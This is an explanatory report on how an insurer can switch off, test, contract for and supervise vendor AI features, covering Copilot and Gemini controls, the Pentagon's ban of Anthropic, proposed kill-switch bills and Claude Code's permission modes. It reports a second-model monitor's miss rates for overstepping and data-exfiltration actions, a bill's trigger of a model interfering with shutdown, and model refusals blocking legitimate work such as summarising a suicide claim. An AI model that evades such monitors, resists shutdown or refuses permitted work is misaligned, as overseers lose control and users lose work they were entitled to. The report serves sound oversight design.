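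Switching a feature off may not remove what the vendor has already learned from the user's content. Google's "smart features", such as suggested text in Gmail, use people's content to work, and Google may also use that content to improve them. Once a user turns off a feature's setting, Google stops using the content for that feature, but it may keep what it learned while improving the feature. Google states that it never uses Workspace data to train generative AI models, which narrows the issue.

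### Delays and updates

Changes to Workspace Intelligence may not take full effect for up to 48 hours. TechTarget reports that the feature went live within one to three days of its announcement, so switching off a source could take about as long as the launch did. A two-day delay is acceptable for a policy change but not for an emergency. If the insurer's triage switch were that slow, another 2,000 claims could get a faulty score after someone turned the triage off.

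Updates can add AI features that the customer hasn't chosen. Slack has a separate setting that lets a workspace's primary owner block future AI features, but it doesn't cover Slackbot. If Slackbot is on, its new functions arrive automatically, although some, such as web search, may have their own switch. Turning Slackbot on also hides the separate settings for search answers and message explanations, because Slackbot then produces both.

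Mozilla promises in *AI controls are coming to Firefox* that users' choices will stay in place across updates. That is useful, but the effects of a setting can still change. Google warns that a feature may later require a data source that is optional today. An administrator who turned off Calendar last year might then lose a feature without changing the setting.

Customers have less to keep track of if new features start switched off. Instructure's *IgniteAI Features Supplement* (2025), a contract document from an education software company, states that all IgniteAI features are off until the customer enables them. SAP's *Customer Control Options* states that administrators of its business software often have to activate AI features and accept extra terms. This is a weaker commitment than Instructure's because it says "often" rather than "all" and appears in training material rather than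 a contract.

A customer can also make this its own rule. Harvey Mudd College's *AI* page says that its IT department turns off anything labelled "AI", where possible, until the department has reviewed and approved it. The rule covers only features that are labelled "AI" and can be switched off, so it would miss background functions like Avetta's.

### What else stops working

A vendor can make customers reluctant to switch off a feature by tying it to something they need. Engadget's *How to de-Gemini your Google apps* found that fully turning off smart features also removed spelling and grammar corrections and stopped Gmail from sorting incoming mail. Engadget sees this as a way to discourage people from turning Gemini off. Whatever the reason, an insurer that sends hundreds of letters a day will hesitate to lose spelling corrections.

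Engadget suggests keeping the settings for Gmail, Chat and Meet on and turning off those for the rest of Workspace. On a work account, this doesn't remove Gemini from Docs or Sheets, because only an administrator can do that. Google leaves smart features off by default for people in the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland and Japan, so an insurer with offices in Dublin and New York may start with different settings in each.

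The right switch for turning off Microsoft's Copilot assistant can be hard to find. For people signed in with a personal account, Microsoft provides an "Enable Copilot" checkbox in each app. They can also use the account's privacy settings, but *how to disable copilot on office app*, a thread on Microsoft's help forum, warns that this also turns off suggested replies in Outlook, text predictions in Word and automatic descriptions of images. Losing the image descriptions could make documents harder for blind colleagues to use.

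Purdue University's *How to Remove Copilot from Microsoft 365 Apps* gives staff several methods. One removes the Copilot button but leaves a floating icon on the page. In another, an administrator makes a change that can take up to 24 hours.

Administrators can struggle too. In *How to disable Copilot in Microsoft 365 for an organization?*, Bereket (2026) asked for help after several failed attempts. The checkbox was missing, Copilot still worked after a change to the privacy settings, and removing the separate Copilot app left Copilot inside Word and Excel. The right control may have been somewhere else, since Windows Latest (2026) lists four places where Microsoft now keeps its supported controls.

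### Checking that a feature is off

The insurer can test the summary writer in six steps:

1. While the feature is still on, an administrator creates a test account and an invented claim containing an unusual name. The administrator checks that a summary appears and finds the traffic and log entries it produces. Without this step, finding nothing later might only mean looking in the wrong place.
2. The administrator turns the feature off, notes the time, and keeps asking for a summary until none appears. This includes trying the mobile app and any other product that can open the claim.
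3. A technician requests a summary directly through the platform's programming interface (API), using the test account's permissions. If the vendor has only hidden the button, the platform may still return one.
4. The technician checks the insurer's outgoing network traffic for connections to the AI service.
5. The insurer asks the vendor for its log of requests to the model and searches for the unusual name.
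6. The administrator exports the history of the setting, which should show who changed it and when. After each update, the team repeats the second and third steps.

The fourth step works best when the software contacts the AI service from the insurer's own computers. Microsoft, for example, publishes the network addresses that Copilot Chat uses, so a customer can look for them in its network traffic. But the claims platform runs on the vendor's servers. If those servers send a claim to the model developer, nothing unusual leaves the insurer's network, and the insurer can detect it only from the vendor's records.

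Usage reports are also easy to misread. Microsoft's report for Copilot Chat counts active users and the prompts they submit. A count of zero would show that nobody submitted a prompt, but not that users were blocked from doing so or that no AI ran in the background.

In TechTarget's article, the consultant Robert Kirk advises customers to review how settings have changed over time, check for traffic to the model, and get a signed statement from the vendor covering the relevant period. The signed statement is the weakest evidence, since the vendor is vouching for itself, but it can cover systems the customer cannot inspect. The insurer should also run its test from one account in each group of users, because a setting that works for claims handlers may not apply to managers.

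### Terms to put in the contract

A test shows only what the software does today. Kirk points out that a vendor can remove or rename a setting in a later release without breaking the agreement, while a promise in the contract still binds it. For the claims platform, the insurer might ask for these terms:

| Term | What the vendor might promise |
|---|---|
| Notice | To give 30 days' warning before it changes an AI feature, the model behind it or the companies that receive claim data |
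| Consent | To keep new AI functions off until the insurer accepts them in writing |
| Right to disable | To let the insurer turn off each named feature, including background ones, within an hour and without losing the others |
| Fixed model version | To keep the current triage version available for six months after releasing a new one |
| Audit | To let the insurer inspect logs and setting histories once a year and after any serious error |

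Notice alone isn't enough. If the insurer learns in March that the vendor will add a new model in April but has no right to refuse, it can only prepare for the change or leave the vendor. A right to approve every change would go too far, because the vendor would need approval even to fix a spelling mistake. A sensible limit is to require consent only when a change sends data to a new company, lets the software take a new kind of action, or affects decisions about claims.

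A fixed version is the hardest term to get, because the developer may retire the underlying model. The insurer should ask how much notice the developer must give the vendor. The contract also needs an exception for urgent security fixes, and it should require the vendor to tell the insurer afterwards what changed.

The insurer can ask the vendor about off settings before the contract stage. US colleges and universities do this with a shared questionnaire, the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit (HECVAT). Campus Technology's *Educause HECVAT Vendor Assessment Tool Gets an Upgrade* (2025) reports that version 4 added questions about AI. One of them, AIGN-02, asks whether customers can turn off AI features for their whole account or for individual users.

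HECVAT Pro's *AI Feature Control and Opt-Out Options*, a commercial guide to the questionnaire, lists two common vendor failings. Some vendors provide a single switch that breaks basic functions, and others provide one for the whole account but none for individual users. A vendor that answers "yes" to AIGN-02 has mostly told the customer whom the setting covers, so the insurer should also ask the other six questions.

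### Published model clauses

The insurer can start from the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a full set of terms for public bodies. The Commission describes the clauses as a working document and not its official position. They turn the oversight requirements of Article 14 of the AI Act into supplier promises that the buyer can enforce before the Act's postponed rules apply.

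An optional annex lets the buyer specify the oversight measures it wants. An insurer could use it to require a separate switch for each feature, which Article 14 doesn't clearly guarantee. The supplier must keep the logs under its control until the contract ends and then hand them over. Another option gives the buyer real-time access to the logs. If the supplier has reason to think the system no longer meets the terms, it must correct the problem immediately.

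The buyer can also audit the supplier once a year or after a substantial modification. The buyer pays for its own auditor. It also owes the supplier a reasonable fee, unless the audit finds that the supplier has broken its obligations. A supplier that misses a reasonable deadline for repairs is in default.

The clauses are weaker on updates. They count new versions as part of the same AI system and require the supplier to reassess it after a substantial modification, but they don't give the buyer the right to refuse a new version or stay on the old one. The insurer would have to add both rights.

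The European Commission also publishes a shorter set of clauses for AI that is not high-risk (*Updated EU AI model contractual clauses*), which may fit the claims platform better. Private companies can use these texts too. *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, an opinion article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, says they are fast becoming a source of best practice for private contracts.

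Australia's government has a template for buying AI as a cloud service, the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)*. It includes a "circuit breaker" clause on intervening in the AI system or disengaging it, along with clauses on incident notices and logging. Under another clause, the buyer isn't bound by extra terms that the seller makes a user accept by clicking "I agree". Without such a clause, a handler who clicks through a pop-up to try a new feature might appear to accept terms that the insurer's lawyers had rejected.

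The law firm Johnson Winter Slattery (2025) objects that Australia's model clauses overlook the buyer's role in using AI safely. The buyer often supplies the data, and a seller can't easily check the quality of data it doesn't control. The insurer should expect the same objection from its vendor and accept responsibility for the claim files it uploads.

### What the vendor can still change or refuse

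Even a well-negotiated contract leaves the vendor some powers, including the power to withdraw a feature. On 15 April 2026, Microsoft removed Copilot from Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote for Copilot Chat users without a paid Copilot licence. It kept Copilot in Outlook and in a separate app, according to Purdue University's *Microsoft removes in-app Copilot Chat features for non-licensed users*. Windows Central's *Microsoft 365 is paywalling most of Copilot in Office apps* (2026) reported the change the month before, citing a notice to administrators. A month is enough time to warn staff, but perhaps not to replace a tool they use every day. The insurer needs a fallback both for features it switches off and for features the vendor withdraws.

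Vendors and model developers also keep safeguards that customers can't remove. A developer can train its model to refuse certain requests and can forbid certain uses in its terms. This is reasonable, because a customer that could remove every safeguard could use the model to harm other people. But safeguards can interfere with legitimate work. For instance, the summary writer might refuse to summarise a claim file that describes a suicide. The insurer should ask its vendor for a written list of these limits, and ask whether a refusal alerts a handler or just leaves the summary blank.

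### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026, a disagreement over limits of this kind led the US government to ban Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, as a supplier. Anthropic held a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, which had used Claude since March 2025 under a policy written for government users. In September 2025, the Pentagon insisted on having the model for "all lawful uses". According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

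In March, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. It ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

The Pentagon's supporters argue that a supplier should not decide which lawful orders the military can carry out. They see this as the issue whether or not the Pentagon planned mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Its spokesperson, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in either, WFMD reports. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the practical argument that if a supplier reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system, the military can't be sure what the system will do when it is needed.

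Anthropic says it has no "kill switch" and can't control how the military uses Claude after deployment, according to MLex's *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*. It also argues that the law targets hostile foreign actors, and that the Pentagon was retaliating for Anthropic's public statements about AI safety.

The two sides were partly talking about different kinds of control. A company with no remote access can't switch a model off in the middle of an operation. But it can train the model to refuse certain tasks before handing it over, and the model will still refuse them wherever it runs. Anthropic could therefore be right that it had no kill switch, and the Pentagon could also be right that Anthropic's choices affected what Claude would do.

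The courts have reached different results under the two laws. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside one designation. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record "slim". The law in that case defines the risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and the court found that a company enforcing its contract in good faith did not fit that description.

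On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this law covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training restrictions into Claude counted as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive. The majority also accepted the Pentagon's choice of a "clean break" over a slower review of each system that used Claude.

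The majority had some evidence that the limits mattered in practice. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks that government users requested. Anthropic and the government had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that Congress meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, and that it should not apply to a US company that openly builds in safety limits.

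The appeals ruling stands for now. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government.

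An insurer that dislikes a supplier's limit can't ban the supplier from a whole market, so it has to negotiate or buy something else. But if the insurer holds a defence contract and its claims vendor uses Claude, the dispute could force it to stop using the vendor's platform for that work. National Law Review notes that it is unclear how far the ban reaches into back-office software. The insurer's contract should require the vendor to name its model developer and say who pays for a replacement if the government bans the model.

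### Bills on compulsory shutdown

US lawmakers have also proposed letting the government order a shutdown. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the best-developed of these proposals in July. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require companies to be able to stop a powerful model from running, suspend particular users and shut the model down. The bill covers models that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. It applies to companies that offer such a model to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

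The insurer would not be covered if it only used the software for its own claims. The underlying model's developer might be covered, and so might a very large vendor that builds the model into its product. A shutdown order to either could stop the insurer's summaries, triage and payments at the same time.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after a "covered incident". Examples include a model interfering with a lawful instruction to shut down, or unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The company would have to tell users about the order as soon as practicable, but the bill sets no minimum notice. Ignoring an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

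The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would then have five days to decide. The order would stay in force during that time, so a mistaken shutdown could last a week before the Secretary ruled on the request. Only the company that received the order could use this procedure, so the insurer would have to wait while its handlers processed claims by hand.

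Under the bill, an order must be proportionate to the incident, but the Secretary only has to consider requiring companies to build in milder steps than a shutdown, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability, or moving customers to an earlier version. This is looser than the graduated response Lieu describes, with a shutdown only as a last resort.

ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* describes two related proposals. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST develop standards for controlling AI agents. Supporters of an AI Emergency Button Act tried to fast-track it in the Senate, but the Senate blocked the attempt on 16 September. None of these bills is law, and any that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse unless reintroduced.

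Security companies that ITPro interviewed disagreed about the idea. Charlotte Wilson of Check Point doubted that anyone could find every copy of an AI system to turn it off. Gary Barlet of Illumio warned that a sudden shutdown could disrupt businesses, but also thought that clear rules might make companies more willing to invest in AI.

Customers may not be ready to stop their own AI. In a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, cited by ITPro, 79% had no tested way to shut down a running AI agent in real time. Kiteworks sells data security software, so it has an interest in a high figure. Some of the 79% may also have an off switch they have never tried.

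## Setting the level of human oversight for each use case

The insurer can run an AI feature unsupervised, run it under some degree of supervision, or switch it off. The payment agent and the summary writer need different levels of oversight, and the insurer may change either level as it learns how often that feature goes wrong.

### Five levels

| Level | What a person does | Example at the insurer |
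|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | Says yes or no before every action | The payment agent in its first weeks |
| Approve listed kinds | Says yes or no only to actions on a list | Payments over €500, and any change of bank account |
| Watch | Follows the work as it happens and can interrupt | The agent answers a claimant in a live chat |
| Check samples | Reviews some finished actions | Fifty claim summaries a week |
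| No review | Does nothing unless somebody reports a problem | Naming scanned documents |

At the first two levels, the software stops at approval points until a person says yes or no, while at the other three it continues without waiting for approval.

A supervisor can oversee software by watching it only if it works slowly enough to follow. An agent that made 1,000 payments in an eight-hour day would make one about every 29 seconds, and a supervisor who opened a claim file to check one payment would miss several others. A live chat moves only as fast as the claimant types, so a handler can step in before the agent promises something wrong.

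Unlike the levels above it, sampling is mainly a way to measure how often the system fails. An insurer that checks 50 summaries out of several thousand will miss nearly all the bad ones, but it can estimate the summary writer's failure rate. If 5% of summaries are normally bad, the sample should contain two or three, so finding eight in one week suggests that something has changed.

### How other scales divide the range

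Engineers ranked automation like this long before AI agents. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens set out ten levels in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). At the lowest level, the computer offers no help. Around the middle, it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and one level higher, it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At the highest level, it decides and acts without involving anyone.

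They also distinguished between gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and argued that each could have its own level. The claims platform needs separate levels because errors in its summaries, recommendations and payments cause different harm.

Newer scales are simpler. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, published in 2025 by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, names five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Singapore adapted this scale for its guidance to companies, which the government launched in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), has four levels. The Spanish supervisor AESIA describes two ways of supervising a system's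 actions, "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". They line up roughly as follows:

| Insurer's level | IMDA | AESIA |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | Agent proposes, human operates | Human in the loop |
| Approve listed kinds | Agent and human collaborate, or agent operates and human approves | No equivalent |
| Watch | Agent and human collaborate | No equivalent |
| Check samples | Agent operates, human observes | Human on the loop |
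| No review | Agent operates, human observes | No equivalent |

IMDA's two middle levels differ mainly in how often the agent has to check with a person. When agent and human collaborate, the agent needs approval for significant steps, such as any payment, and the person can take over at any time. When the agent operates and the human approves, the agent checks with the person only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount, or when something fails.

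At IMDA's last level, auditing the agent's work afterwards is optional. The insurer should treat audited and unaudited work as separate levels, because without an audit the insurer might not notice for months that the agent was getting worse.

AESIA recommends human approval of every action in high-risk uses, even when there are many. It advises against relying on later review in these uses because harm to people's rights can be hard to reverse. At every level, it also wants a "human in command" who has final responsibility for the system. IMDA considers continuous oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale and prefers approval points for high-stakes or irreversible actions. AESIA's approach would require 50 hours of checking a day at the insurer. IMDA's approach suits the insurer better, since its platform is probably not high-risk under EU law.

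A customer can also reduce the need for supervision by limiting what an agent can do. IMDA distinguishes an agent's autonomy from its "action-space", the range of actions its tools allow. For example, an agent that can draft letters but has no tool for sending them needs no approval point for sending.

### When prior approval is worth its cost

Prior approval takes time on every action but prevents a loss on only a few. For a whole use case, it pays when:

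error rate × loss per error × chance the reviewer catches the error > cost of one review

Suppose 2% of the agent's payments are wrong, each wrong payment costs the insurer €300 on average, and a handler who reviews a wrong payment catches it 60% of the time. Each review then saves an average of:

0.02 × €300 × 0.6 = €3.60

A review takes three minutes. If a handler's time costs €40 an hour, each review costs €2, so the insurer gains €1.60 for every payment it reviews and should require approval.

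If the insurer holds payments until evening so that it can cancel mistakes, the average loss falls to €50. A review then saves only €0.60 but still costs €2, so checking samples is enough.

Summaries are wrong more often, say 5% of the time, but each bad one wastes only about €5 of a handler's time. Reviewing a summary saves an average of 0.05 × €5 × 0.6 = €0.15, which is less than any review would cost. This assumes that handlers still open the claim file. If they began deciding claims from the summary alone, a bad one could cause a wrong decision, and a €2 review would be worthwhile once the average loss per bad summary passed about €67.

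The €50 figure for payments also depends on somebody noticing the mistake before evening. For example, the average is €50 if the insurer catches ten of every eleven mistakes in time, at a cost of €25 each, and loses the full €300 on the eleventh. If it missed slightly more than half of the mistakes, the average would exceed €167 and prior approval would again be worth its cost.

An average loss doesn't show which payments are most worth reviewing. Suppose three-quarters of the payments are small, with an average loss of €100 per mistake, and the rest are large, with an average loss of €900. The overall average is €300, but reviewing a small payment saves only €1.20, while reviewing a large one saves €10.80. Per 1,000 payments, reviewing all of them saves the insurer €1,600 after costs. Reviewing only the 250 large ones saves €2,200 after costs, so the insurer should put large payments on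 the approval list and sample the small ones.

Handlers also hold some correct payments by mistake. If they do this with 1% of correct payments, and each mistake costs €40 to sort out, approval costs another 39 cents per payment. That doesn't change the answer for the average payment here, but it could in a closer case.

### Where the numbers come from, and what they leave out

The insurer can measure the error rate while handlers are still approving everything, as long as somebody carefully checks a sample of the approved payments for mistakes the handlers missed. To measure how many mistakes handlers catch, it could use the "forced error" mode that AESIA suggests vendors build, in which the software makes deliberate mistakes and the customer counts how many the staff notice. AESIA would allow this only in a test environment, since a planted mistake in live work could become a real one.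 However, staff who know they are in a test may read more carefully than usual.

The loss per error is harder to estimate, especially for rare disasters. IMDA lists factors that make errors more serious, such as access to sensitive data, connections to outside systems and actions that are hard to reverse. It also lists factors that make errors more likely, such as complex tasks, several agents working together, and agents supplied by an outside company with limited transparency. An insurer that bought its agent from a vendor should therefore be cautious about accepting the error rate the vendor reports.

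The rule also leaves out anything the insurer can't or won't put a price on. A wrong denial may save the insurer money while leaving a family in a flooded house. Some reviews are compulsory whatever they cost. Colorado, for example, requires a professional review before a health insurer denies care as medically unnecessary. An insurer might also require approval for every action that is hard to reverse, but this can produce many requests. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless agent runs through a gate based on Waghmare and Sufi's reversibility classes, the runs would have triggered 1,904 approval requests.

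Companies without reliable prices can use a rougher score. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, introduced an agent to handle its own IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how much harm a mistake would do, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then set three levels:

- For 60% of requests, such as password resets, the agent works with the employee who asked and no engineer is involved. A reviewer audits a selection every two weeks.
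- For 30%, such as corrections to the links between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, and an engineer must approve it.
- For the remaining 10%, such as security changes, the agent does nothing.

Dayos retired its old ticketing system within 45 days and reports saving $121,000 a year on licences. The case study gives no error rates, so it doesn't show whether Dayos chose the right levels. Dayos classes access requests as fully reversible and lets the agent handle them without an engineer, although it doesn't let the agent change permissions. That classification looks doubtful, because an employee given access by mistake could read confidential files, such as salary records, before an engineer withdraws it.

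### When two people must agree

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act requires at least two people to separately verify and confirm an identification by a remote biometric system, such as one that matches faces in a crowd against a database, before a customer acts on it. Each must have the necessary competence, training and authority. Like the rest of Article 14, this requirement doesn't apply yet.

The second check is not required for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception may therefore remove the protection in some of the uses where a false match could do the most harm.

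The insurer's platform doesn't identify faces, but the insurer could borrow the idea of a second check for large payments. If two handlers each catch 60% of wrong payments and work independently, both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so together they catch 84%, which is 24 percentage points more than one handler catches. For the average payment, the second check saves 0.02 × €300 × 0.24 = €1.44, less than the €2 it costs. For the large payments, it saves €4.32 and is worth doing.

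In practice the gain is probably smaller, because a second handler is more likely to miss a mistake that the first one missed. The second check may also become little more than a formality if the second handler can see that a colleague has already approved the payment. The platform should hide the first handler's decision until the second has decided.

### Permission modes in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and changing software, lets its users choose among several oversight levels. It can read files, edit them, run commands and use the network. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six modes:

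| Mode | What the agent can do without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual | Read files |
| Accept edits | Also edit files and run common file commands in the working folder |
| Plan | Read and explore, but make no edits until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | Everything, subject to checks by a second AI model |
| Don't ask | Only what the user has approved in advance; the software refuses the rest |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything |

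Manual mode is close to the insurer's "approve everything", and "accept edits" resembles approving listed kinds of action. In plan mode, the user makes one decision about a whole group of actions. A handler could approve a list of 50 payments in the same way, which would be quicker than approving each one separately, but a bad entry would be easier to miss.

The "Don't ask" setting is useful when nobody is there to answer. It limits the agent to a fixed list of permitted actions and never makes it wait for input. The insurer could use a similar setting at night, so that the agent files documents but leaves payments for the morning.

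Even in "bypass permissions" mode, rules that forbid an action or require the user's approval still apply. Anthropic recommends the mode only inside an isolated computer or container, where a mistake can't affect anything important.

### Letting a second model approve

Anthropic introduced auto mode in Claude Code to reduce approval fatigue, when people see so many requests that they stop paying close attention. Users accepted 93% of manual prompts, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

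This figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless. Most of what a coding agent does is harmless, so even an attentive user would accept nearly everything. The share of harmful requests that users refused would be a better measure of attention, but the article doesn't give it. Whether review saves the insurer money depends on the equivalent share for its handlers. If tired handlers caught fewer than one in three wrong payments, reviewing the average payment would cost more than it saved.

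In auto mode, Claude Code allows read-only actions and most edits in the working folder without a check. It sends most other actions to the second model, which makes a quick, cautious decision. If the quick check flags an action, the model considers it again more carefully. Anthropic tested the quick check alone and the two together:

| Result | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
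| Overstepping actions missed, from 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to send data out missed, from 1,000 invented cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The careful second look makes the tool much less annoying but lets more harmful actions through. The 52 real cases were actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and all came from Anthropic's own employees, whose work may differ from other customers'. With a sample that small, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6, while current versions use Claude Sonnet 5 by default.

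Anthropic presents auto mode as a clear improvement on running with no checks. It accepts that the mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully, and it advises against using it to replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

When the second model blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and the user gets prompts again. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the next prompted action. Customers can't change these limits, according to Anthropic's current documentation.

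In an unattended run, there may be nobody to answer a prompt. Anthropic's original article said the software would then end the run. The current documentation says Claude keeps working without the blocked action. This saves the rest of the job, but the user may not learn of the problem until the run is over. An insurer with a similar agent working overnight should alert whoever is on duty when the agent's actions are repeatedly blocked.

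Cursor, which sells a competing coding tool, also has an automatic reviewer. Cursor reports that the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats that use it have at least one interruption. The 4% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 0.4%, because it includes harmful actions that the reviewer correctly blocked.

Suppose the insurer added an automatic reviewer that stopped half of all wrong payments at almost no cost. The error rate among the payments reaching handlers would fall to about 1%. A handler's review would then save about €1.80, less than its €2 cost, so the insurer could stop asking handlers to approve the average payment. But the remaining mistakes may be the hard ones, which would make handlers more likely to miss them, including expensive ones. An automatic reviewer also could not replace the people whom Article 14 requires for high-risk systems.

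### How supervision changes with experience

As people get used to an agent, they tend to manually approve fewer of its actions and interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions.

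Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops.

Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when needed. On the insurer's scale, users move from approving everything to watching as they gain experience. The explanation is plausible, and users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction. But users who approve less may also interrupt more because more mistakes reach them. The study didn't measure how many mistakes either group missed, so it can't show which way of supervising is safer.

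The setting matters too. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code asked for approval by default, so users had to choose to give up the prompts. Claude Code is also mostly for programmers, who can often test the result and restore an earlier version, whereas an insurance claims handler can't test a payment to see whether it should have gone out.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi found that more than a fifth of agent tools were irreversible, but they counted the tools available, while Anthropic counted how often agents used them. At 0.8%, an agent that took 10,000 actions a day would still take 80 irreversible ones.

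Humans were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes tedious when there are hundreds, so the customer has to choose in advance which steps should require approval. These figures are approximate because Claude made all the classifications and Anthropic couldn't see reviews that customers carried out in their own systems.

### Combining settings from the company, team and user

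Several people may set the oversight level for the same agent, so the insurer needs a rule for combining their settings. The simplest rule is to apply the strictest setting. The company then sets a minimum, which teams and users can raise but not lower.

For example, the insurer requires approval for payments over €500. The injury team lowers its limit to €200 because its claims are complicated, and a trainee on that team chooses to have every payment wait for their approval. All three settings can apply at once. If the theft team raises its limit to €1,000, the platform should still require approval for payments over €500.

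*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) applies a stricter version of this principle to chains of delegation. Each person or agent in the chain can pass on only some of its own permissions, so the last agent has the fewest. If the company lets the payment agent edit notes and pay up to €500, a second agent working for the payment agent can't pay €600. Tallam's test software followed this rule in every trial, but Tallam hasn't tested the full design with working agents.

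Many products use a different rule, in which the highest-ranking setting takes precedence. In Claude Code, an organisation's setting normally overrides a project's, which overrides a user's, according to Anthropic's page on settings. This stops a user from loosening the organisation's rule, but it can also stop a cautious user from tightening it. Anthropic therefore makes exceptions for a few security settings, where a stricter choice at a lower level still applies. The insurer should ask its vendor whether the administrator's choice or the strictest choice applies to each setting.

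Claude Code also makes it easier to tighten oversight than to loosen it in some ways. Software projects can include settings files, which a developer receives along with the code. Rules in these files that forbid an action or require approval apply immediately, while rules that allow an action apply only after the developer has said they trust the project. Project settings files also can't make a session start in auto or bypass mode.

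Setting a default level of oversight doesn't stop users from choosing a lower one. An organisation can make every Claude Code terminal session start in manual mode, but users can still switch to auto mode unless an administrator disables it separately. The vendor can also change the default. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic's launch announcement, gave developers instructions for turning the mode on. In current versions, sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode unless somebody has chosen otherwise or the organisation uses Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law. A customer that relied on the old default could find a model approving actions that its staff used to approve.

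Policies can also fail to reach some of the software they are meant for. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* explains that if an organisation delivers policies by several routes, Claude Code by default uses the highest-ranking source and ignores most settings from the others without warning. Administrators can combine the sources instead, and the strictest value then applies to locks. A policy stored on an employee's computer doesn't reach sessions that run on Anthropic's servers, and a change made in the online console can take an hour to reach a running session. The insurer should test its minimum from the mobile app and the API as well as from the handler's usual screen.

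Teams will sometimes have good reason to use less oversight than the minimum. If the theft team's small payments have been almost faultless for six months, the €500 limit may be too strict. The team should ask whoever owns the minimum to grant an exception, and the platform should record who approved it, which payments it covers, what evidence supported it and when it expires. Without an expiry date, an exception made for one storm could still apply two winters later. The platform itself should enforce the limit. IMDA recommends this over instructing the agent to ask for approval first, because an agent may not follow its instructions.

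### Loosening supervision in stages

A customer can loosen supervision in stages as an AI system builds a track record. Suppose a clinic pilots an AI system that prescribes acne creams from a short list. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

These stages correspond to approving everything, reviewing everything afterwards and checking samples. Limiting the treatments also limits the damage a mistake can do, so loosening supervision early is more reasonable.

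Reaching the 100th patient doesn't show that the system prescribes accurately, so the results should decide whether it moves to the next stage. Even if physicians found no errors in 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, because a system with that rate would have about a 5% chance of making no errors in 100 cases. After 500 cases without an error, the equivalent limit is about 0.6%.

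Those limits assume that the physicians catch every error. If they caught only 60%, the limits would rise to about 5% and 1%. Before reducing review, the people running a pilot should estimate what share of errors the physicians catch, for example by asking a second physician to examine some of the same cases without seeing the first one's answers. They should also wait long enough for delayed harm to appear, such as a skin reaction that might develop weeks after a physician approved the prescription.

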